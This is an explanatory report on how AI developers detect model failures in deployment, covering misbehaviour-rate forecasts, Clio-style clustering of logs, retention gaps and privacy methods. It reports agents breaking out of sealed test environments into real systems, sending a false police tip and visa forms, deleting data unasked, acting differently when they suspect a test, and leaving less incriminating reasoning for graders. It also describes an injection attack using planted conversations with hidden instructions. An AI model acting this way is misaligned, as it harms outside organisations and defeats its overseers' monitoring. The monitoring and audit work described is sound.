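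In a retrospective test, Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have revealed the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common failure.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate had tripled from GPT-5.2's 11, while the simulation predicted a steep fall that would have led a provider relying on it to think the problem was nearly solved.

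The researchers looked for the cause of such errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This made the users' messages exactly right, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from that environment. Without them, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the real service, which they say they have since fixed.

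#### Swings in the rate during one deployment

A model's failure rate can vary during its deployment. When the researchers tracked the three earlier models week by week, the median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. The biggest changes between models, however, were larger than the biggest changes within one model's deployment. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt and other settings during these periods, so the variation within a deployment doesn't come from users alone.

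A sample from one week may therefore poorly predict the next week's failure rate, even if the sample is large and the grader is perfect. The GPT-5.4 results cover only the second and third weeks after release. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, although they drew their own from a longer period.

#### New and very rare failures

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 0.003%, and their search of real conversations found none. By the rule of three, a sample of 700,000 could have supported a limit of about 0.0004% if the search were sure to notice a single case. They set theirs seven times higher because they assumed only that their automated search would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours. If the search could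 overlook something that appeared ten times, the limit does not hold.

OpenAI says the method can't measure known failures that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could use stratified sampling to measure rarer ones. Stratified sampling would not help with a failure that depends on a new feature, because no old conversation could contain the situation that triggers it.

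#### Later uses of the method

OpenAI has kept using Deployment Simulation but has done few further checks of its forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced that model's real failure rates to within a median factor of 1.2. This measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model's failure rates. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much to compare the old and new figures.

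To test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. A second language model imitated the files and online services Astra would have used, so that Astra could not damage anything real. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a grader flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

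A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but there are two possible explanations besides better behaviour. One is that Astra more often suspected it was being tested. Its written reasoning suggested this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. The other is that the grader may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. The grader relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the grader caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, it would produce half as many flags for Astra even if the two models behaved equally badly.

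### What outsiders can estimate from WildChat

Only a provider can sample its private traffic, but outside researchers can use WildChat, a public dataset of about one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave users free access to ChatGPT models through a public website, and the users agreed to the release of their conversations with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding that reasoning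 from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could have been due to chance.

Those results are surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use. But errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks) as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting.

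A public dataset also lets researchers compare models from different companies, which can't share private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response was misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they repeated the grading with o3, but o3 is also from OpenAI.

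## Searching logs for failures nobody expected

A grader counts only the kinds of failure that someone has described to it. Suppose a chat assistant cannot set reminders but often says it has set one when a user asks. A grader that checks for invented citations or hateful remarks won't flag these conversations, and a user who misses an appointment may blame the phone. If the problem occurs in one conversation in 2,000, staff who read a random sample will rarely see it, and they can easily dismiss a single odd reply.

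Clustering lets people search logs without a list of failures to look for. Software groups similar conversations from a large number of them, and people look through the groups for anything they didn't expect. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this, now called Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio works in seven steps:

1. It takes a random sample of conversations. Analysts can narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns US politics.
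2. It records several attributes of each conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Software can count the messages, but a model has to answer open questions such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Each answer is a summary of at most two sentences that should leave out names and other personal details.
3. Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, like points that lie close together on a map.
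4. An algorithm called k-means divides the points into k groups. It places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats this until the groups settle.
5. A model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a name and a short description that distinguish the group from its neighbours.
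6. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. A model also checks the descriptions and removes groups that would reveal private information.
7. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, so that analysts can start with a few dozen and open the ones that interest them.

The k-means algorithm looks for groups that make this sum small:

Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the point for conversation i, and μᵢ is the centre of the group that contains it. A few dozen unusual conversations add little to the sum, so giving them their own centre would reduce it only slightly. A larger k makes small groups more likely. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would escape notice.

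In the last step, the number of groups at each level is a fixed fraction of the number at the level below. For L levels, the fraction is (top/bottom)^(1/(L − 1)), where top and bottom are the numbers of groups at the highest and lowest levels. With three levels, 1,000 groups at the bottom and ten at the top, the fraction is one tenth, so the middle level has 100 groups.

### Where a false promise could surface or disappear

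In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the assistant that can't set reminders would falsely promise to set one about 50 times. Suppose Clio groups the sample by what the user requested, producing 1,000 groups averaging 100 conversations each.

The summaries will then show that someone wanted a reminder about, for instance, a dental appointment, but not what the assistant replied, because the question didn't cover replies. An analyst could still discover the failure if most of the 50 summaries end up in one group with a name like "Set reminders for appointments and medication". An analyst who knows that the assistant can't set reminders would wonder what it had been telling these users, and could run Clio again with a question about its replies.

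The failure could also be missed at several points. Perhaps 30 of the 50 users asked for the reminder at the end of a long conversation about something else, such as planning a trip. Anthropic's staff checked Clio's summaries and found that their main fault was sometimes omitting requests from long conversations on several topics. If all 30 of these requests were omitted, only 20 of the 50 summaries would mention a reminder.

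Clio might not put those 20 in the same group. Reminders about the dentist could join a group about dental care, and reminders about bills a group about household budgets. If four of the 100 conversations in the dental group are about reminders, the 50 examples given to the model that names the group will include about two of them, and the model will choose a name that fits the other 48. If the 20 form their own group but the minimum size is 25, Clio will drop it. Even if the group is large enough, it may be two levels down in a category called "Help with personal planning", which nobody has a reason to open.

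Clio would be much more likely to surface the failure if it summarized what the assistant said it had done for the user. Those summaries would be similar whether the reminder was about teeth or bills. But an analyst who chooses to summarize conversations this way probably already suspects that the assistant makes false claims about its actions. With clustering, the provider doesn't have to list every failure in advance, but someone still has to decide which aspect of the conversations to compare.

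### What the validation measured

Anthropic tested whether Clio could recover topics that the researchers already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, and Claude generated narrower subjects within them and wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations. The researchers then gave it the 20 topics, and it assigned each group to one of them. Clio placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

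Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical topics. Tamkin and colleagues think this is partly because Claude was evasive about these topics, which affected both Clio's performance and the quality of the test conversations. Some of the topics also overlapped.

This is good evidence that Clio can show what people commonly talk about, but finding an unexpected failure is much harder. Each of the 20 topics made up about 5% of the data, or nearly 1,000 conversations, while a failure as common as the false reminders would have appeared in about ten. The researchers also supplied the list of correct topics, and nobody has such a list when searching for an unknown failure. When Clio formed its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

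Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the method on 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Summarising the conversations accounted for $45 of this.

### Coordinated abuse and classifier errors

Anthropic's safety staff use a version of Clio that has no privacy check on descriptions and keeps small groups that the ordinary version would drop. They can also trace a group back to the accounts in it, so Anthropic lets only a few authorised people see the results.

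Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic, which revealed that someone was running a network of automated accounts to produce spam. A grader that judged the conversations one at a time would have flagged none of them, because no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Clio also exposed a set of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Staff reviewed the suspicious conversations by hand before removing the accounts.

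Clio has also helped Anthropic find errors in the classifiers it uses to detect harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, on a scale of 1 to 5, in a sample of 500,000 from autumn 2024. The researchers then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked at the groups where they differed.

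The classifiers flagged many conversations in some groups with low scores, including requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged few conversations in some other groups, despite high scores. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

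A provider can use this comparison to find a grader's blind spots without knowing in advance where they are. The comparison can't reveal a blind spot that the concern score shares, because the researchers treated that score as correct. They had checked it against human scores on only 200 conversations, where the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84.

### When every conversation seems to have a problem

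Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) warns that the groups can be misread, most seriously when Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation without being allowed to answer "nothing". Claude will then find a fault, however small, in every conversation. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a real problem, the groups will appear to describe 100,000 problems, 99% of them trivial or imaginary.

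Anthropic recommends including an answer option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select conversations before grouping them. Both remedies rely on a model to tell failures from sound conversations, so false flags can again outnumber real cases when the failure is rare. In a 2026 pilot project with outside researchers, Anthropic withheld all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

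The names and descriptions also tend to make behaviour sound worse than it is. In Clio's instructions to the model, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour "are slightly preferred", and Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. It may therefore label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". This bias helps a safety team that wants to miss as little as possible, but it makes the groups a poor basis for estimating how often a model behaves badly.

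The size of a group is unreliable too. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups, and Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to release, which can combine unrelated activities. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each goes into only one group. If a group called "Assistant makes false promises" doubles in size between two months, the failure may have become more common, or the algorithm may have grouped the conversations differently.

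The original study measured accuracy on questions about the topic of a conversation. It did not validate questions about how the model behaved, which are the most likely to reveal failures. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is. An analyst who discovered the false reminders through Clio would therefore need to define the failure, write a grader for it and check that grader against human labels.

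### Searching old logs after a first case

Clustering works only for failures that recur. OpenAI's calculator hacking was common enough to form a pattern. But Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Once someone knows of one rare case, however, they can search old logs for others like it.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did this with transcripts of its own tests rather than production traffic. The company already held the transcripts, and they contained no customer data. If stored logs alone were enough to reveal failures, these transcripts should have been enough.

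On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

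The earliest incidents dated from April. Their transcripts had been stored for about three months, and a search found them in a day. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that it and the partner that ran the test environment could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic called its review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, objected in a letter that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates support this objection, since Anthropic had the transcripts from April onwards but did not begin searching them until two days after another company described a similar failure.

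#### What the first search missed

In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that was to investigate the incidents, Anthropic found transcripts that the July search had missed. They revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. Software first selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

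Finding the known cases again is a sensible check, but four cases are too few to show what share of incidents the search catches. A search that catches 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 24%). Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unfamiliar cases.

A model that reviews transcripts can also misinterpret them. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to classify the systems it was attacking as simulated.

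Anthropic's staff at first accepted a similar explanation. In July the company wrote that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because it believed they were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model's behaviour. In September, after further experiments, the company concluded that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

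#### An alert within three days

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar incident much sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July 2026. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They later checked all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of them, the earliest from 25 July.

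Detection took about three days instead of several months because an alert showed staff when and where to look. AISI was partly lucky. The alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system designed to watch the test, and one agent triggered it by using an anonymity network. If that agent had used an ordinary connection, it might have continued for longer. AISI has since begun auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

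Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier the company has added to watch tests as they run. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should greatly shorten the delay in discovering the kind of failure the company now knows about.

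#### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Another failure was in the records before Anthropic noticed it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

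The police also had a record of the tip, though they did not know about the incident until Anthropic contacted them. They then found the message among the website's submissions, where it had been marked as spam and never passed on to them. This kept the tip from harming an investigation, but it also meant that no detective had the chance to notice it was false and ask who had sent it.

Anthropic's earlier searches had different targets. The monitors it described on 31 August covered recent tests of unreleased models, and Haiku 4.5 had already been on the market for months. The search of 481 million transcripts was much broader, but Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, rates the newly disclosed actions as significantly less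 severe than those. A search for break-ins could therefore have covered the transcript of the false tip and correctly found no break-in in it.

The October report covers four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that they include 20 incomplete visa applications that Claude agents sent to the US State Department in May and August. The public learned of the May applications about five months later, and the August ones were sent after Anthropic had begun reviewing past tests. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

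These cases support the warning that companies may store logs without reading them, and they show that a search for one kind of failure can miss another. Cost is only part of the reason. Anthropic could afford to search hundreds of millions of transcripts by September, but before July it had no particular reason to check whether Claude had reached the internet, because it believed the test environments were sealed. OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to check. News of a first case can therefore help other companies detect similar failures sooner too, if they have kept their logs and are willing to search them.

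The October disclosures prompted the White House to require AI companies to report such incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Cross describes the requirement as a demand that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents. The public may therefore learn of a failure sooner after the company discovers it. But a company can disclose only what it has found, and the false tip was in a log that nobody at Anthropic had checked for it for most of the 81 days.

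## Conversations that cannot be read

Anthropic was able to find its January 2026 break-in seven months later because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. Customers' conversations often aren't kept that long, and some never reach the provider. Users can delete chats or refuse to have them analysed, businesses can sign contracts that forbid storage, and some models run on machines that send nothing to the model's developer.

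### What providers keep

The rules for consumers are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and those for companies that send requests from their own software, through a programming interface or API, are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. The main gaps are:

| Conversation | Why it is out of view | What the provider still has |
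|---|---|---|
| Chat by a user who has opted out | The user refused its use for improving models | The stored text, which some studies leave out |
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT | The user chose not to save it | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Deleted chat | The user removed it | Usually nothing after 30 days |
| Request through Anthropic's API | Standard terms for businesses | Usually nothing after 30 days |
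| Request under zero data retention | Special contract | Results of automatic safety checks |
| Chat with a model on the user's own device | The text never leaves the device | Only what the software reports back |
| Chat with a downloaded open-weight model | No provider runs the model | Nothing |

Anthropic can still study some conversations from users who opt out of model training. According to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may use conversations that its safety systems flag for possible rule violations, and it keeps rated conversations for up to five years. These exceptions don't cover an unflagged conversation in which the user accepted a wrong answer and didn't rate it.

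Many failures take more than 30 days to detect. The Codex bug that slowed scientific programs and the false tip to the Philadelphia police each took more than two months to become known. If the only evidence of those failures had been in API traffic deleted after 30 days, the earliest cases would have been gone by the time anyone knew what to search for.

### Zero data retention

Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that, under this arrangement, Anthropic does not store a customer's requests or the model's responses after returning the responses. It does keep the results of its safety classifiers, which look for violations of its usage policy. Anthropic could later count how many of a customer's requests a classifier had flagged, but could not run a new grader on the text or check whether the old flags were correct.

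The customer can keep a copy of its own conversations but cannot see those of other customers. If a model misstates refund rules at 200 companies, each may find a few odd cases and have no reason to suspect a common cause.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and began keeping requests and responses for 30 days. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and a classifier that checks each request separately can miss the pattern. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. When customers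 use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the stored data stays with those companies instead.

Anthropic relaxed the rule on 23 November, when it began a public test of a system that it says can detect sophisticated misuse without Anthropic storing customers' text (*Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta*, Anthropic, 2026). Business customers can now keep the requests and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). This preserves the records, but in many separate places, so nobody can search them all for a failure just discovered elsewhere.

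### Requests that cannot be joined

Even when the provider has the text, it may not know which requests belong together. A customer's software may split one task among several agents, each sending its own requests. One agent might draw up a list of accounts to close and another might close them. If the list is wrong, the second agent's requests look sensible on their own.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by a model to run a program, send a message or take some other action. The researchers had no reliable way to group the calls into sessions, so they analysed each one separately. Claude classified 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000, as irreversible. The researchers could not read the underlying data to check those classifications, and they could not tell whether, for example, a financial trade that Claude ordered had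 gone through. A person at the customer's company might also have reviewed the action before it took effect.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs that product itself. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, so Anthropic can learn little from its sessions about agents that answer customers or handle medical records.

Models that run on a user's own computer leave even less to study. The developer of an app could have it report crashes or ratings, but a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it offline creates no record anywhere else. The model's developer also can't withdraw a faulty version from people who already have it, so a failure can keep happening after it is discovered without anyone counting the new cases.

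### How the readable conversations may differ

Published studies exclude some conversations by design. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation left out business accounts and users who had opted out. In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers study its users' conversations, but not those of Team, Enterprise or API customers.

These gaps would do little harm if the hidden conversations failed as often as the readable ones. Let r be the share of traffic that researchers can read. Then

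overall failure rate = r × (rate in readable traffic) + (1 − r) × (rate in hidden traffic).

Suppose researchers can read 60% of the traffic and find a failure rate of 1% in it. If the model fails half as often in the other 40%, the overall rate is 0.8%. If it fails three times as often there, the overall rate is 1.8%. Reading more of the visible conversations would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

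Failure rates vary with the subject of the conversation. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships, far more than in those about programming. People may well prefer temporary chats for personal matters. If 5% of ordinary chats and 20% of temporary ones were about relationships, and the rate for all other subjects was 1%, the overall rates would be 1.35% and 2.4%. A study of only ordinary chats would then miss the chats where the problem was most common.

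Failures could be more or less common in business traffic than in consumer traffic. Companies may give agents longer and riskier tasks, but they may also test the results more carefully.

### Why rare failures vanish from summaries

Clio protects individuals by dropping every group with too few conversations or accounts. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000. Google used a minimum of 50 conversations per group in its own 2026 study. With that minimum, a sample of 250,000 could be expected to show a failure only if it occurred at least once in 5,000 conversations and every case landed in the same group.

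A larger sample helps, because five million conversations would contain about 50 cases. Processing that many would cost about $2,400 at Clio's 2024 price of roughly $49 per 100,000 conversations. But Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per group substantially, which would push the limit back up. This minimum also hides common failures that are concentrated in a few accounts. If one customer's agent made the same mistake a thousand times, Clio would drop the group because all thousand conversations came from a single account.

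The version of Clio that Anthropic's safety staff use keeps small groups, so this limit applies mainly to researchers and the public.

Minimum sizes also protect people less well than they appear to. Anthropic gives the example of a published group of 100 conversations where 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. The system withholds the third category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one user was highly frustrated. An attacker who knew who was in the group and the moods of the other 99 could work out the remaining person's mood by subtraction.

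### What differential privacy does to a count of five

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn in this way, however much they already know. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

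Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's conversation can change the probability of any published result only slightly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, that change can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

To meet the definition, software adds random noise to each count before anyone sees it. One method draws a whole number k, positive or negative, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|), and adds it to the true count. If five conversations contain a failure, the published figure behaves like this:

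| ε | Typical error (standard deviation) | Chance that 5 becomes 0 or less | Chance that 5 becomes 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 32% | 32% |

With ε = 0.1, a failure that never happened would show a count of five or more 32% of the time, so an analyst who saw a count of five could conclude almost nothing. The same noise barely affects a count of 5,000, because an error of 14 is about 0.3% of the total.

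Asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers would reduce the noise, but each answer also reduces privacy. The values of ε add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 each have a total ε of 10. Researchers therefore set a total in advance, called the privacy budget, and divide it among their questions.

### Google's Urania

Clio has no such guarantee. It relies on a model to leave out private details, and Tamkin and colleagues thought that formal guarantees would be difficult to apply to its rich descriptions. Liu and colleagues, who work at Google, built Urania to provide one:

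1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers, much as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest centre.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold.
4. For each remaining group, a model reads a few conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
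5. A model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the description receives only keywords, never a conversation, so it can't repeat a private detail from one, even if someone tricks it into trying. This also makes unexpected failures harder to find. In two of the versions that Liu and colleagues tested, the keyword list had about 200 entries. For the assistant that falsely promises to set reminders, the list might include "reminder" but probably not "false promise". A private selection step favours words found in many conversations, so a new and rare problem is unlikely to add any to the list. An empty group can also pass the size threshold by chance, and Urania then gives it random keywords and describes a topic that nobody discussed.

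#### Two million conversations about images

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania to study how people make images with Google's Gemini. They sorted 2.1 million conversations from the first quarter of 2026 into about 800 groups without anyone looking at an image or a prompt. The total privacy budget was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result at most about 4% more likely.

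The counts may have needed less noise than the budget of 0.04 suggests, because the researchers used a random sample. Sampling already gives each person some protection, since their conversation probably wasn't included.

The study measured what people asked for and how they asked, such as whether they wanted different lighting or the background removed, but it did not examine what Gemini produced. If a user asked for a labelled diagram of the heart and got one with the valves in the wrong places, the study would record a request for a medical illustration. The researchers also could not check by hand whether the model had classified the conversations correctly. They call their results directional and not necessarily precise.

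One possible sign of failure is a "full reprompt", in which the user discards an image and tries again with nearly the same words. The rate was highest in Cambodia, at 21.2% of conversations, followed by Hong Kong at 18.9%. Gemini may understand Khmer prompts less well, or users in Cambodia may like to see several versions. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the prompts with the images, which the method prevents.

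Evidence on how much quality Urania loses is mixed. Tucker-Ray and colleagues cite tests in which evaluators preferred some of its summaries to those of a method without the privacy guarantee. In *CALLIOPE*, a paper on another Google project, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) found that Urania's quality falls quickly under strict privacy settings, until it can no longer produce a reasonable number of groups. Calliope avoids this by having a model propose topics from noisy keyword counts instead of clustering the conversations. Under strict settings, it gives fewer and broader topics. With complete privacy, the model would propose topics from its general knowledge alone, and they would look reasonable but contain no information about the conversations. Calliope deliberately suppresses rare keywords, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare failures either.

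### Outside researchers and Claude's conversations

In spring 2026, three outside groups chose their own questions to study about Claude's use: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code sessions of consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

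The research groups could ask any question that Claude could answer by reading one conversation, such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions, and the groups tested them on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on its own servers. The researchers never saw the conversations. They received names and descriptions of categories of conversations, with the share of conversations in each.

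Mistakes were hard to catch. Anthropic's researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was an imperfect place to test the questions, since its users favour casual and creative requests. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to see why.

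Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say over which data to share. It reviewed every group from the open-ended questions and withheld one Oxford question entirely. For the other questions, it removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of groups, covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations. The team let the researchers see most violations of Anthropic's rules but held back descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, a sensible precaution because publishing those methods would help others copy them. But a user who gets around a safeguard has exposed a failure, and the outside researchers had to rely on Anthropic to notice and act on failures of this kind.

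The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the researchers' drafts only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information and accuracy. The researchers could publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic did review the drafts, and it asked for corrections to how they described its method. It had chosen groups it already knew and trusted, and it paid for the processing. The researchers had much more independence than outsiders usually get, but they still depended on the company for access, the sample and the assurance that nothing important was missing.

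The early results show what kind of question the arrangement can answer. Stanford's researchers found that in more than half of the conversations, users handed Claude a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo. They also found that friction between users and Claude was common and often led to better work. But they could not look up a legal answer Claude had given and check whether it was right.

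### Two tests of Clio's privacy

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people in it. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 of credit to use Claude, with an offer of more. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. They couldn't connect the project's use to any person or organisation.

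Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report a much less comforting result in *CLIOPATRA*, where they attacked their own copy of Clio, built from Anthropic's published description. They had Claude write 100 realistic conversations in which someone revealed a disease, and tested each one separately among 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The hypothetical attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted fake conversations that resembled the target conversation and contained hidden instructions. If Clio grouped the fake conversations with the target, the instructions could cause the model to mention the disease in the group's description.

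When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease in 39% of cases. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22%, so the attacker could have got some of these right without Clio. A stricter version of the attack, which gave an answer only when a description contained one, answered in 17% of cases and was right every time. Clio normally has another model check descriptions for private information, but that model flagged none of the leaks in a separate test of this kind of leak.

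The two tests made different assumptions:

| | CLIOPATRA | Imperial College audit |
|---|---|---|
| System | A local copy of Clio | Results from Anthropic's own system |
| Conversations | Invented medical chats among 1,000 public ones | Three samples of about 250,000 real ones |
| Planted conversations | Yes | No |
| Target's conversation in the sample | Always | Only by chance |
| Result | 39% of diseases named, 22% by guessing | Nobody identified |

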